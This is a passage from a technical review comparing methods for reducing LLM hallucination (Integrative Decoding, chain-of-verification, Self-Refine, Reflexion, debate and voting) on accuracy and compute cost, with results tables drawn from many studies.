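Reusing work across samples might reduce the computation needed. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reports up to three times faster sampling with this approach, but tested it for detecting errors, not for writing long answers.

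### More true claims, and a slightly larger share

The paper's headline gains over greedy decoding are 11.2 percentage points on TruthfulQA, 15.4 on Biographies and 8.5 on LongFact. Each is the largest gain among six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B achieved it on TruthfulQA (51.6% to 62.8%) and Biographies (26.6% to 42.0%), and Gemma 2 9B on LongFact (71.9% to 80.4%). The average gains across the six models are 7.1, 8.3 and 4.9 points, respectively.

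The TruthfulQA figure is the share of answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. For Biographies, the model lists five achievements of a computer scientist, and the figure is the share that are correct. The LongFact figure combines precision with recall, where recall is the number of true claims divided by 128. The next table shows these measures separately, with the greedy decoding result before each arrow and the Integrative Decoding result after it.

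| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | Biographies: correct | LongFact: precision | LongFact: true claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 88.1% → 89.0% | 97 → 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 92.2% | 90 → 99 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 74.9% → 78.8% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 91.2% → 91.8% | 78 → 88 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 56.3% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 35.5% | 90.0% → 91.7% | 73 → 82 |
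| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 95.7% → 97.1% | 75 → 89 |
| GLM-4 9B | 58.5% → 65.1% | 28.7% → 36.2% | 87.2% → 89.2% | 80 → 85 |

The number of true claims rose for all six models, so the method didn't gain precision by shortening the text. On LongFact, the improvement was mostly in the number of true claims, while precision rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. For Llama 3 8B, the figures imply that answers grew from about 100 claims to 108, while false claims fell from about ten to eight. On Biographies, the same model's average number of correct achievements per scientist rose from 1.28 to 2.00.

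The LongFact results depend heavily on the grader, GPT-4, which checked the claims without reference documents and so could miss errors it would make itself. GPT-4 had information from Wikipedia when grading Biographies and the reference answers when grading TruthfulQA.

### Comparison with the other consistency methods

Cheng and colleagues tested several other ways of using multiple samples. One gives the model all the samples and asks it to extract the facts and write a new answer. Fine-grained self-consistency, from *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024), uses segments that the samples have in common. Self-endorsement checks every claim against every other sample, then either selects the best response or writes a new one. Checking ten samples of 20 claims each takes 1,800 comparisons.

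The changes below are the lowest and highest among the six models, in percentage points except in the last column. The delay multipliers come from the test with four samples.

| Method | Delay | TruthfulQA: truthful | Biographies: correct | LongFact: precision | LongFact: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency | 9× | −4.4 to +3.4 | −0.7 to +5.0 | −2.1 to −0.1 | −4 to +4 |
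| Rewriting from all samples | 19× | −3.9 to +4.9 | −1.2 to +7.4 | −5.0 to +1.5 | −33 to +2 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 19× | +1.0 to +4.9 | −1.2 to +3.0 | −0.1 to +3.1 | −31 to −4 |
| Self-endorsement, selecting | 82× | −0.2 to +4.6 | −1.4 to +10.1 | +0.1 to +2.5 | −3 to 0 |
| Self-endorsement, rewriting | 71× | −5.3 to +6.6 | −1.5 to +13.3 | −2.9 to +1.8 | −29 to −16 |
| Integrative Decoding | 11× | +3.7 to +10.0 | +1.1 to +15.4 | +0.6 to +2.2 | +2 to +15 |

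Only Integrative Decoding improved all four measures on every model. Fine-grained self-consistency raised precision more on some models, but its answers lost 4 to 31 true claims.

Integrative Decoding used 16 samples on LongFact and universal self-consistency used four, so the two methods did not use equal compute. The delay multiplier of 11 also comes from a test with four samples, so it is too low for the LongFact gains. If machine time grows in proportion to the number of samples, those gains took about 44 times as much of it as the baseline.

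Three students also graded Llama 3 8B's answers to 128 TruthfulQA questions. They rated 65.6% of the Integrative Decoding answers truthful, compared with 64.1% for rewriting from all samples and 59.4% for universal self-consistency. The difference from rewriting is only two questions, though Cheng and colleagues call the advantage over the other methods significant.

### Does the gain flatten with more samples?

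Cheng and colleagues tested Integrative Decoding on Biographies with 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 samples. They describe the gains as roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the number of samples adds about the same number of points. Each additional sample therefore adds less, though they report no clear plateau by 16. If the pattern held exactly, going from one sample to four would bring half the improvement of going from one to 16.

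Universal self-consistency and rewriting from all samples didn't improve reliably with more samples, and sometimes got worse, especially on Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues also found that universal self-consistency tended to choose the first response. Giving it more samples would therefore probably not close the gap on Biographies.

The researchers repeated the Biographies test on five Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Integrative Decoding raised accuracy by 3.3 to 10.5 points, and larger models generally gained more. The researchers also argue that applying the method to Llama 2 13B helps more than switching to Llama 2 70B, and can use fewer computing resources. Their own measurements make the claim about resources doubtful for a busy server, because with a multiplier of 11, the 13B model would use about twice the compute of one ordinary answer from the 70B model.

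## What does chain-of-verification gain, and how many calls does it take?

In chain-of-verification (CoVe), the model writes a single draft, checks it claim by claim, and then rewrites it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on Meta's Llama 65B. The most thorough version halved the number of false claims in the model's biographies but added no true ones. This version takes about 27 model calls for a text with twelve claims.

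### The four steps and their variants

The same model does every step, with a different prompt each time and no search tool. In one example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, a user asks for politicians born in New York.

1. The model writes a draft, which names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that test its claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
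3. The model answers the questions. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in New York and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. The model reads the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a final list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The variants differ in the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and their answers in one call that includes the draft. The two-step version uses one call to write the questions and another to answer them all without the draft. The factored version answers each question in a separate call, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers. Factor+revise adds one more call per question, in which the model compares the draft's claim with the new answer and labels it consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

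Hiding the draft matters because if the prompt already says Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to repeat that answer and so confirm the error. The factored version beat the joint one on all four of Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests.

A yes/no question can cause the same problem even without the draft, because the question itself repeats the claim. ChatGPT correctly answered Washington, D.C. when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born in Boston. On one of the list tests, factored CoVe reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions, but 55 test questions are too few to conclude much from a three-point difference.

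The comparison in factor+revise can also go wrong. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' example, the draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model answers 1836 to a checking question about when Texas seceded from Mexico. They say the model should detect an inconsistency. But the dates belong to different events and both are correct, so a model that followed this example would delete a true claim.

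### Calls, tokens and delay

For n verification questions, the joint version takes 3 calls, two-step takes 4, factored takes n + 3 and factor+revise takes 2n + 3. Factor+revise uses one call for the draft, one for planning, n for the answers, n for the comparisons and one for the final text.

The number of calls is a poor measure of compute, because most calls produce only a sentence. The estimates below assume a 20-token prompt, a 200-token draft with twelve claims and a 150-token final text. For each claim, the model uses 30 tokens to restate it and write a question about it, 20 to answer the question and 15 to compare the answer with the claim. Every call after the first includes 50 tokens of instructions. The delay column assumes that the model handles the questions in parallel and that reading the input takes no time.

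| Variant | Calls | Generated tokens | All tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 3 | 4.8× | 8.8× | 4.8× |
| Two-step | 4 | 4.8× | 9.8× | 4.8× |
| Factored | 15 | 4.8× | 12.3× | 3.7× |
| Factor+revise | 27 | 5.7× | 19.4× | 3.7× |

Factor+revise generates less than six times as many tokens as the baseline, but it processes about 19 times as many in total because its 24 short calls also take instructions and earlier text as input. It can still be faster than the joint version for a single user because it generates the twelve answers in parallel. On a busy server, this advantage shrinks or disappears because the total work matters more.

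In the biography test, the model planned its questions one sentence at a time, because whole biographies made the prompts too long. For a six-sentence biography, factor+revise would take 32 calls, or 37 if the model also rewrote each sentence separately. Planning the questions for all six sentences in parallel could cut the delay from 3.7 to about 2.2 times the baseline, since writing the questions takes almost half of the total time. The estimates leave out the three worked examples that Dhuliawala and colleagues put in each prompt. The model would have to read them in every call unless the software cached them.

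Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but report no measurement of it. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 2,019 tokens per maths problem with CoVe and 791 without it, or 2.6 times as many. They recorded only one call per problem, so the model apparently wrote the draft, questions and answers in a single response. The factored versions would take more computation. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a factored version with two to four questions per problem, which takes five to seven calls.

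### What Llama 65B gained

The biography results come from a 2023 model and use FActScore, which measures factual precision. Multiplying each score by the average number of claims gives the values in the last two columns. These values are approximate because FActScore averages the precision of individual biographies.

| Method | Factual precision | Claims | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
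| Baseline | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| CoVe, joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| CoVe, factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| CoVe, factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

With factor+revise, the average biography lost 4.3 claims, about 3.8 false and 0.5 true, so CoVe improved the biographies mainly by deleting errors. The separate comparisons seem worthwhile here, since factor+revise kept more true claims and fewer false ones than the factored version. If the model asked one question per claim, it made about 35 extra calls per biography, or roughly nine for each false claim removed.

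Shortening a text at random wouldn't have the same effect. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

CoVe also removed most of the errors in lists. On 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list and raised precision from 17% to 36%. Correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38 per list, a loss of more than a third that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small.

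On a harder list test based on Wikipedia categories, the factored version raised precision from 12% to 22% and lost almost no right answers. The two-step result on this test is unreliable because the reported precision is 21%, but the reported averages of 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong answers imply 49%.

MultiSpanQA was the only test in which CoVe clearly produced more correct answers. It has 418 closed-book questions with several answers each, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. The factored version raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%, so F1, their harmonic mean, rose from 0.39 to 0.48. The checking questions probably help more here because they split the original question into parts, so their answers can supply a missing item as well as reveal a wrong one.

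None of these tests compared CoVe with another method at equal compute, so they don't show that checking was the best use of the extra calls.

### Why checking a weak draft pays off

Only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed for the Boston-style questions were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a model can often identify a false claim when asked about it alone. Part of the gap probably arises because listing politicians born in Boston requires the model to find names that fit a birthplace, while each checking question supplies the name and asks only for the birthplace.

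These two figures could produce the observed gain. Suppose a draft lists 100 names, 17 of them right, and the model keeps only the names that the check confirms. If the check is right 70% of the time, the model keeps about 12 of the 17 right names and 25 of the 83 wrong ones. Precision rises from 17% to 32%, the same precision that factored CoVe achieved. Factored CoVe kept 64% of the right names and 27% of the wrong ones, close to the 70% and 30% assumed here.

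The same check would harm a good draft. If 90 of the 100 names were right, the model would keep 63 right names and 3 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 90% to 95%, but the model would delete 27 right names to remove 7 wrong ones. CoVe is therefore most useful when a model answers separate questions much more reliably than it writes drafts.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The gap appears to be smaller in newer models, though the evidence covers only small ones. The test by ul Islam and colleagues isolates the effect of a longer answer better than the list questions do, because it uses the same five questions in both formats. They built it from 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least. They tested 16 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

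All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time. For almost every model, the answers in the two formats were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of facts, so the difference in accuracy can't exceed about 27 points. That is about half of the 53-point gap that Dhuliawala and colleagues found.

Much of this agreement came from facts that the models got wrong in both formats. If the two results match on about 75% of facts, the paper's other figures imply that these shared errors make up between 38% and 63% of all facts. Asking a separate question can't correct them, but it can expose some of them, because the two wrong answers may differ, and CoVe could then delete the claim.

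Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with 45% when no error came immediately before it. The researchers interpret this as errors causing more errors, but a model that knows little about an obscure topic would show the same pattern. The fall from the first fact to the fifth is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the later questions were harder.

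Larger reasoning models have also made many errors in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored more than ten points lower in factual precision, on average across six tests of long answers, than similar models that don't reason at length before answering. QwQ's answers contained more detail, which may explain part of its lower precision, but DeepSeek-R1's contained less. The comparison didn't test the same facts in separate questions, so it shows that errors in long answers persisted but not that CoVe would remove them. No comparable measurement of the gap covers the leading models of 2026.

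### Independent tests

Tie and colleagues tested CoVe on about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks and averaged the results over models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama and Qwen models. The table also gives their results for chain-of-thought prompting, which has no separate checking step.

| Test | Baseline | Chain of thought | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, several facts combined | 80.8% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
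| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 18.6% | 16.5% | 37.4% |

CoVe did no better than chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, and it slightly lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The GPQA gain is large, but it started from a baseline below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the benchmark's usual four options. Such a low baseline suggests that some responses failed for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as not giving a usable answer. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as 23 points in its text and 19 in its table.

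Tie and colleagues also found that, on HotpotQA, CoVe corrected 52.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers but made 6.7% of its right answers wrong. Claude's baseline accuracy was 88.3%, so it had far more right answers than wrong ones. At these rates, corrections would raise accuracy by 6.1 points and new errors would lower it by 5.9, so it would hardly change.

The gain disappears when baseline accuracy reaches

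corrected share / (corrected share + spoiled share)

which is about 89% for these rates. Above that level, CoVe would lower accuracy unless its checks also became more reliable. On GPQA, where Claude's baseline was 32.3%, the same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V3, one of the most accurate models at baseline, gained little from CoVe and similar methods.

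Some researchers have tried to train models to do the checking in a single call. *Do I Really Know?* presents VeriFY, which trains a model to answer a question, write and answer a checking question, answer the original question again, and judge whether its two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the model abstains. Some answers in the training examples are false, so the researchers exclude them from the training objective to avoid teaching the model false facts.

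The TriviaQA results below compare VeriFY with a method that abstains when several samples disagree. The VeriFY figures are for the version that leaves out everything in an example up to the last false answer.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Baseline | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Agreement among samples | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
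| Llama 3.1 8B | Baseline | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement among samples | 58.4% | 2.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

VeriFY reduced wrong answers by more than half on Gemma and by about a third on Llama, but both models also gave fewer correct answers. Wrong answers fell because the models abstained more often. The token multiplier stays above 1 because the model still writes out the check before each answer. As in joint CoVe, the model can see its first answer when it answers the checking question, although the researchers produced the checking answers for the training examples separately. They didn't compare VeriFY with CoVe.

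### Effects on creativity

Deleting doubtful claims might also make a model's writing less inventive. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested this for CoVe and for DoLa, the layer-contrast method. They distinguish convergent creativity (solving a task within its constraints) from divergent creativity (producing varied or unusual ideas). Neither method had much effect on convergent creativity.

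The researchers measured divergent creativity in two ways. For 199 programming problems, they calculated the share of techniques in the model's solution that didn't appear in any of about 30 human solutions. For stories written under up to 39 constraints, they measured how rarely the text repeated sequences of two to four words. The changes below are relative to each model's baseline, so a 5% increase would raise a score from 0.40 to 0.42.

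| Test | Model | CoVe | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Llama 1B | Up to about +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% |
| Programming | Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% |
| Programming | Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | Mostly below baseline, −2.5% to +3% |
| Stories | Llama 1B | +5% to +8% | About −8% |
| Stories | Llama 8B | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% |
| Stories | Mistral 7B | About +2% | −3% to −2% |

CoVe generally raised divergent creativity and DoLa lowered it, but most of the changes were small. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the checking questions lead the model to consider more alternatives, but they didn't isolate the cause, and any second draft might have the same effect. Shorter texts also tend to score higher on the story measure because they have less room for repetition, and the programming measure counts unusual techniques even if the program doesn't work.

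To explain DoLa's effect, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal states whether it would produce an unusual solution. Classifiers trained on the early layers did this best, and DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions from the final ones. When the researchers instead amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen models without reducing convergent creativity. They didn't test whether this also made the models less accurate.

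## Do self-critique loops beat spending the same compute on more samples?

A self-critique loop criticises and rewrites the whole answer, unlike chain-of-verification, which checks a draft claim by claim. In the most careful equal-compute comparison, which used small models on maths problems, no self-critique loop reliably beat a vote among independent samples, and several did clearly worse. The equal-compute tests on factual questions are less complete, but they don't show a clear advantage for self-critique either.

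### How Self-Refine and Reflexion work

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a loop that needs three prompts and no training.

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It reads the answer and writes feedback on it.
3. It reads the answer and the feedback, and writes an improved version.

The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Each round adds two calls, so three rounds take seven calls. The paper's examples are open-ended tasks, such as making a chatbot's reply about table tennis more engaging or making a program faster. Feedback can nearly always improve such text a little, but a date is either right or wrong, so changing it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

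*Reflexion* (2023) adds a memory of past failures. After each failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again with its reflections in the prompt. In the original design, the environment determines whether an attempt failed, for example by checking whether an agent completed its task. Without an outside signal, the model has to check its own answer, and the loop stops once it marks the answer correct.

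Each further round takes three calls (judge, reflect and retry), so three rounds bring the total to ten. Mirzaei gives a range of one to ten calls, although even an answer the model approves immediately needs a short second call for the verdict.

### Early gains that relied on the right answer

*Reflexion* reported improvements of 20% on HotpotQA's factual questions, 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks and up to 11% on programming. Huang, Chen and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that such tests used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop. A right answer is then never revised into a wrong one, while every wrong answer gets another try.

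Huang and colleagues ran a self-critique loop with and without this help. Without it, one round took three calls and two rounds took five.

| Model | Test | One answer | Up to two rounds, stopping when right | One round, no help | Two rounds, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
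| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

The HotpotQA test is the closest to pure recall, because the models worked closed-book. It had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's fall from 49% to 43% could be chance. GPT-3.5's much larger fall on CommonsenseQA can't be chance, because that test had 1,221 questions. Llama 2 70B fell almost as far, from 64.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonsenseQA often sound relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised accuracy above that of a single answer.

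Elimination could explain much of the gain on CommonsenseQA when the loop stops at the right answer. Each question has five options. A program that discarded each rejected option and picked another at random would correct half of the errors in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, compared with the reported 89.7%.

A vague first prompt can also make self-critique look useful. In one of the original Self-Refine tests, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback step clearly asked for all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5, the loop raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1% with seven calls. They then put the full instruction in the first prompt and reached 81.8% with one call. Adding the loop to this prompt lowered the share to 75.1%.

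### Seven methods at equal token cost

Mirzaei compared seven methods against self-consistency on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. No method had access to the correct answers.

Two of the seven methods, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a version that plans first, produce a single answer. The other five are Self-Refine, Reflexion, a "forced" Reflexion that always completes three rounds, debate between copies of the model, and best-of-N, in which the model picks the best of eight samples. At 7B, Mirzaei ran only chain of thought, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N, so there are 36 comparisons in all.

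The table shows how many percentage points four of the methods fell below a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. An asterisk marks a difference that was significant after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark.

| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-N | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* | −5.6 |
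| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 | Not run |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 | Not run |

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse. Only two of those ten differences remain significant after a stricter correction across all 36. Judging by their p-values, these are best-of-N at 3B and forced Reflexion at 7B, both on MATH-500. Voting did better in all 18 comparisons with Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N, and this pattern is more secure than the individual results.

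Self-Refine didn't beat a single chain of thought in any of the six settings. It matched the single chain's accuracy to the decimal place in five, and in the sixth it lowered the 3B model's MATH-500 accuracy from 61.3% to 58.7%. Either the rewrites rarely changed the final answer, or the corrections and new errors cancelled out. The loop made seven calls but generated only 4.7 to 6.1 times as many tokens as the single answer, because critiques can be short. Voting with the same number of tokens would have raised the 7B model's MATH-500 accuracy from about 68% to 73%.

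Voting's advantage on MATH-500 came partly from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off some long solutions before the final answer. A cutoff ruins a single response but hardly affects a vote. Mirzaei repeated the 7B comparison on the 109 questions that every method had answered in a readable form. Self-Refine's deficit against voting shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while best-of-N moved from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above it, a significant gain. Those questions are easier than the full set, so neither comparison is clearly the right one.

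The study doesn't show how these loops affect factual recall or perform with the leading models of 2026. Mirzaei points out that self-criticism might do better on open-ended writing, where the alternative may be a single arbitrary sample rather than a vote.

### The loop that never ran

With the 1.5B model, Reflexion never reflected or retried, because the model approved its first answer to every question in both benchmarks. Mirzaei in effect measured a single chain of thought followed by a one-sentence verdict. This scored 74.0% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for sampling at equal compute, but the difference wasn't significant. Based on the reported accuracy, the model approved about 39 answers on GSM8K and 81 on MATH-500 that the grader marked wrong.

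The 3B model approved its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so the same loop retried much less often on GSM8K. Accuracy figures alone can't reveal this failure to retry. Mirzaei recommends also reporting how often such a loop retries, and added the forced version to test what reflection does when it happens. Mirzaei tried only one wording of the request for a verdict, and other wordings may give different results.

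Larger models can have the same problem with facts. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge answers as right or wrong. On HotpotQA, it approved 99.4% of the right answers but recognised only 2.9% of the wrong ones. The paper's overall figure implies that about 33 of every 100 answers were wrong, of which GPT-4 would have caught about one. A loop that relied on these verdicts would almost never retry. GPT-4 recognised 6.0% of the wrong answers on CommonsenseQA and 46.1% on MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. A model can recheck the steps of a calculation, but a false memory may look just as plausible on a second reading.

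### Letting the model choose among eight samples

Best-of-N takes nine calls, eight to generate the samples and one for the model to choose among them. A program can also choose by counting votes among the same eight samples, so comparing the two choices is an especially clean test of the model's self-judgement.

| Model and test | Model chooses | Votes counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
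| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting votes did better than letting the model choose in every row, though at 7B the differences were too small to rule out chance. The smallest model chose the first sample about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that position influenced its choice more than content. The 7B model disagreed with the vote on only 8 of 150 GSM8K questions and 24 of 150 MATH-500 questions. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the model only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the 7B model overruled the majority less often. These percentages come from very few questions, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

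Mirzaei found that best-of-N scored 14.1 points below a vote that generated the same number of tokens, using a 3B model on MATH-500. The gap grew to 16.8 points when the comparison also counted the tokens the model reads.

### Equal-cost tests on factual questions

Wang and colleagues limited every method to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting prompts as well as generated text. Self-consistency beat Reflexion and debate on four of five tests, including CommonsenseQA, and roughly tied with the other methods on the fifth, HotpotQA. Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three. It beat self-consistency by a large margin when it could check its answers against the correct ones, so errors in judging its own answers were a large part of the problem.

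Weighting each vote by the model's confidence in its answer beat a plain count on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA and a set of university-level problems. With 100 questions per test, the standard error is as much as five percentage points, so despite the tie on HotpotQA there could still be a modest difference in either direction. GPT-4's accuracy on HotpotQA was also well above the 49% that Huang and colleagues measured closed-book, so the model may have had supporting documents.

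*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports a larger comparison on factual questions. One open-weight Qwen model, one DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models answered questions from FRAMES and the hardest MuSiQue questions, which need four facts in sequence. Under a fixed limit on reasoning tokens, each model either used all its tokens for one chain of thought or divided them among several independent attempts, from which a judge picked the best. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two tests.

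| Limit on reasoning tokens | One chain | Judge picks among several |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Splitting a small token budget leaves too little for each attempt. The difference almost disappears at 10,000 tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.9% on FRAMES when a model chose among several attempts and 69.2% with a single chain. The budgets are maximums, and the single chain generally used far fewer tokens, so it is more token-efficient than the table shows. Tran and Kiela's results count against splitting a small budget and letting a model choose the answer. But they didn't test a loop that rewrites its own answer, or a majority vote, which might have done better on the same answers.

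In a debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. Huang and colleagues found that a debate among three copies with two rounds of revision, which takes nine calls, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a vote among nine samples scored 88.2%. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains why debate may add little. Suppose each copy's belief is as if it had seen three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, or 60% in favour. If it reads five more answers from copies with the same belief, on average three will be right, making six out of ten, which is still 60%. A single debate may go either way, but the expected belief doesn't change. The argument assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, which may not hold when a copy can point to a clear mistake. On professional medicine questions,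 debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.5% to 81.6%, slightly above the 79.4% for a vote among their first answers, which needs no further calls. With Llama 3.1 8B, the debates scored between 58.5% and 80.2%, and the vote scored 82.0%.

### Gains in more recent tests

Some recent tests find that self-critique helps. Tie and colleagues averaged results over several models and found that Self-Refine raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 85.5%, about two points more than chain-of-thought prompting alone. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. They didn't compare the loop with a vote over samples using the same compute.

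Tie and colleagues' largest gain was on GPQA, from 18.6% to 40.7%. As with CoVe's gain on the same test, part of it may come from rewrites that only made an answer readable to the grading program. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from changes in format, and attributes most of the apparent gains in models of up to 12 billion parameters to format. It provisionally reports the same for one much larger model. It didn't analyze Tie and colleagues' experiments, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

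The answer format can also affect whether revision helps. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) tested five rounds of revision on questions about ambiguous pronouns. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell from 18.3% to 16.7% when it wrote its own answers, but rose from 28.3% to 32.5% when it chose from a list.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models than the early studies did. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that require finding values to satisfy a list of conditions, where a second attempt removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. On a reasoning benchmark, self-critique also helped more in the parts where answers were easier to verify. It brought little or no gain on tasks such as recommending films.

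Their test closest to factual knowledge uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Each model answered, criticised its answer and then revised it, which took three calls. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Model | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
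| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

Only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. The first four models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, so the critique did not reliably identify which answers needed changing. Accuracy rose because the models had many more wrong answers than right ones to change. Answering again without the critique might have had a similar effect, and a vote among three samples would have tested this. Stav and colleagues leave sampling and voting to future work.

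### Models trained to check their answers

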